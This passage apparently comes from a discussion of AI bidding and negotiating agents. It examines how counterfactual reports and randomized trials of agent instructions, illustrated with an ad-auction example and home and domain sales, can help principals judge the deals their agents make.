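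A principal's approval of a deal means more when the principal has something to compare it with. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, the buyers and sellers of the web domain saw both their old agreement and a proposed new one, so they could choose the better one without knowing the other side's limits. A bidding agent could offer its principal a similar choice by reporting what other instructions would have earned. For the bicycle shop, learning that a target of 1.5 would have made $9 instead of $6 would be more useful than most campaign statistics, and the platform has the data to report it.

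Such a report usually has to assume that rivals would have bid the same, which can make it badly wrong. In the bad equilibrium of the four-slot example, advertiser 1 entered a budget of $20 and won $42.10 of value. At the prices it faced then, a budget of $10 would have bought only slot 1, worth $2.10, so the report would show the lower budget as much worse. But if advertiser 1 had actually entered $10 and the other agent had adjusted, advertiser 1 could have won $72.10 of value.

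Trials with real changes avoid this error. A company whose agent negotiates for thousands of people could vary the instructions at random among those who agree, and publish the average result of each version. A family selling one house can't compare versions from its own sale, but it could use these averages. The company would need to update them regularly, because once most sellers had switched to the best version, the buyers' agents would face different opponents and respond differently.
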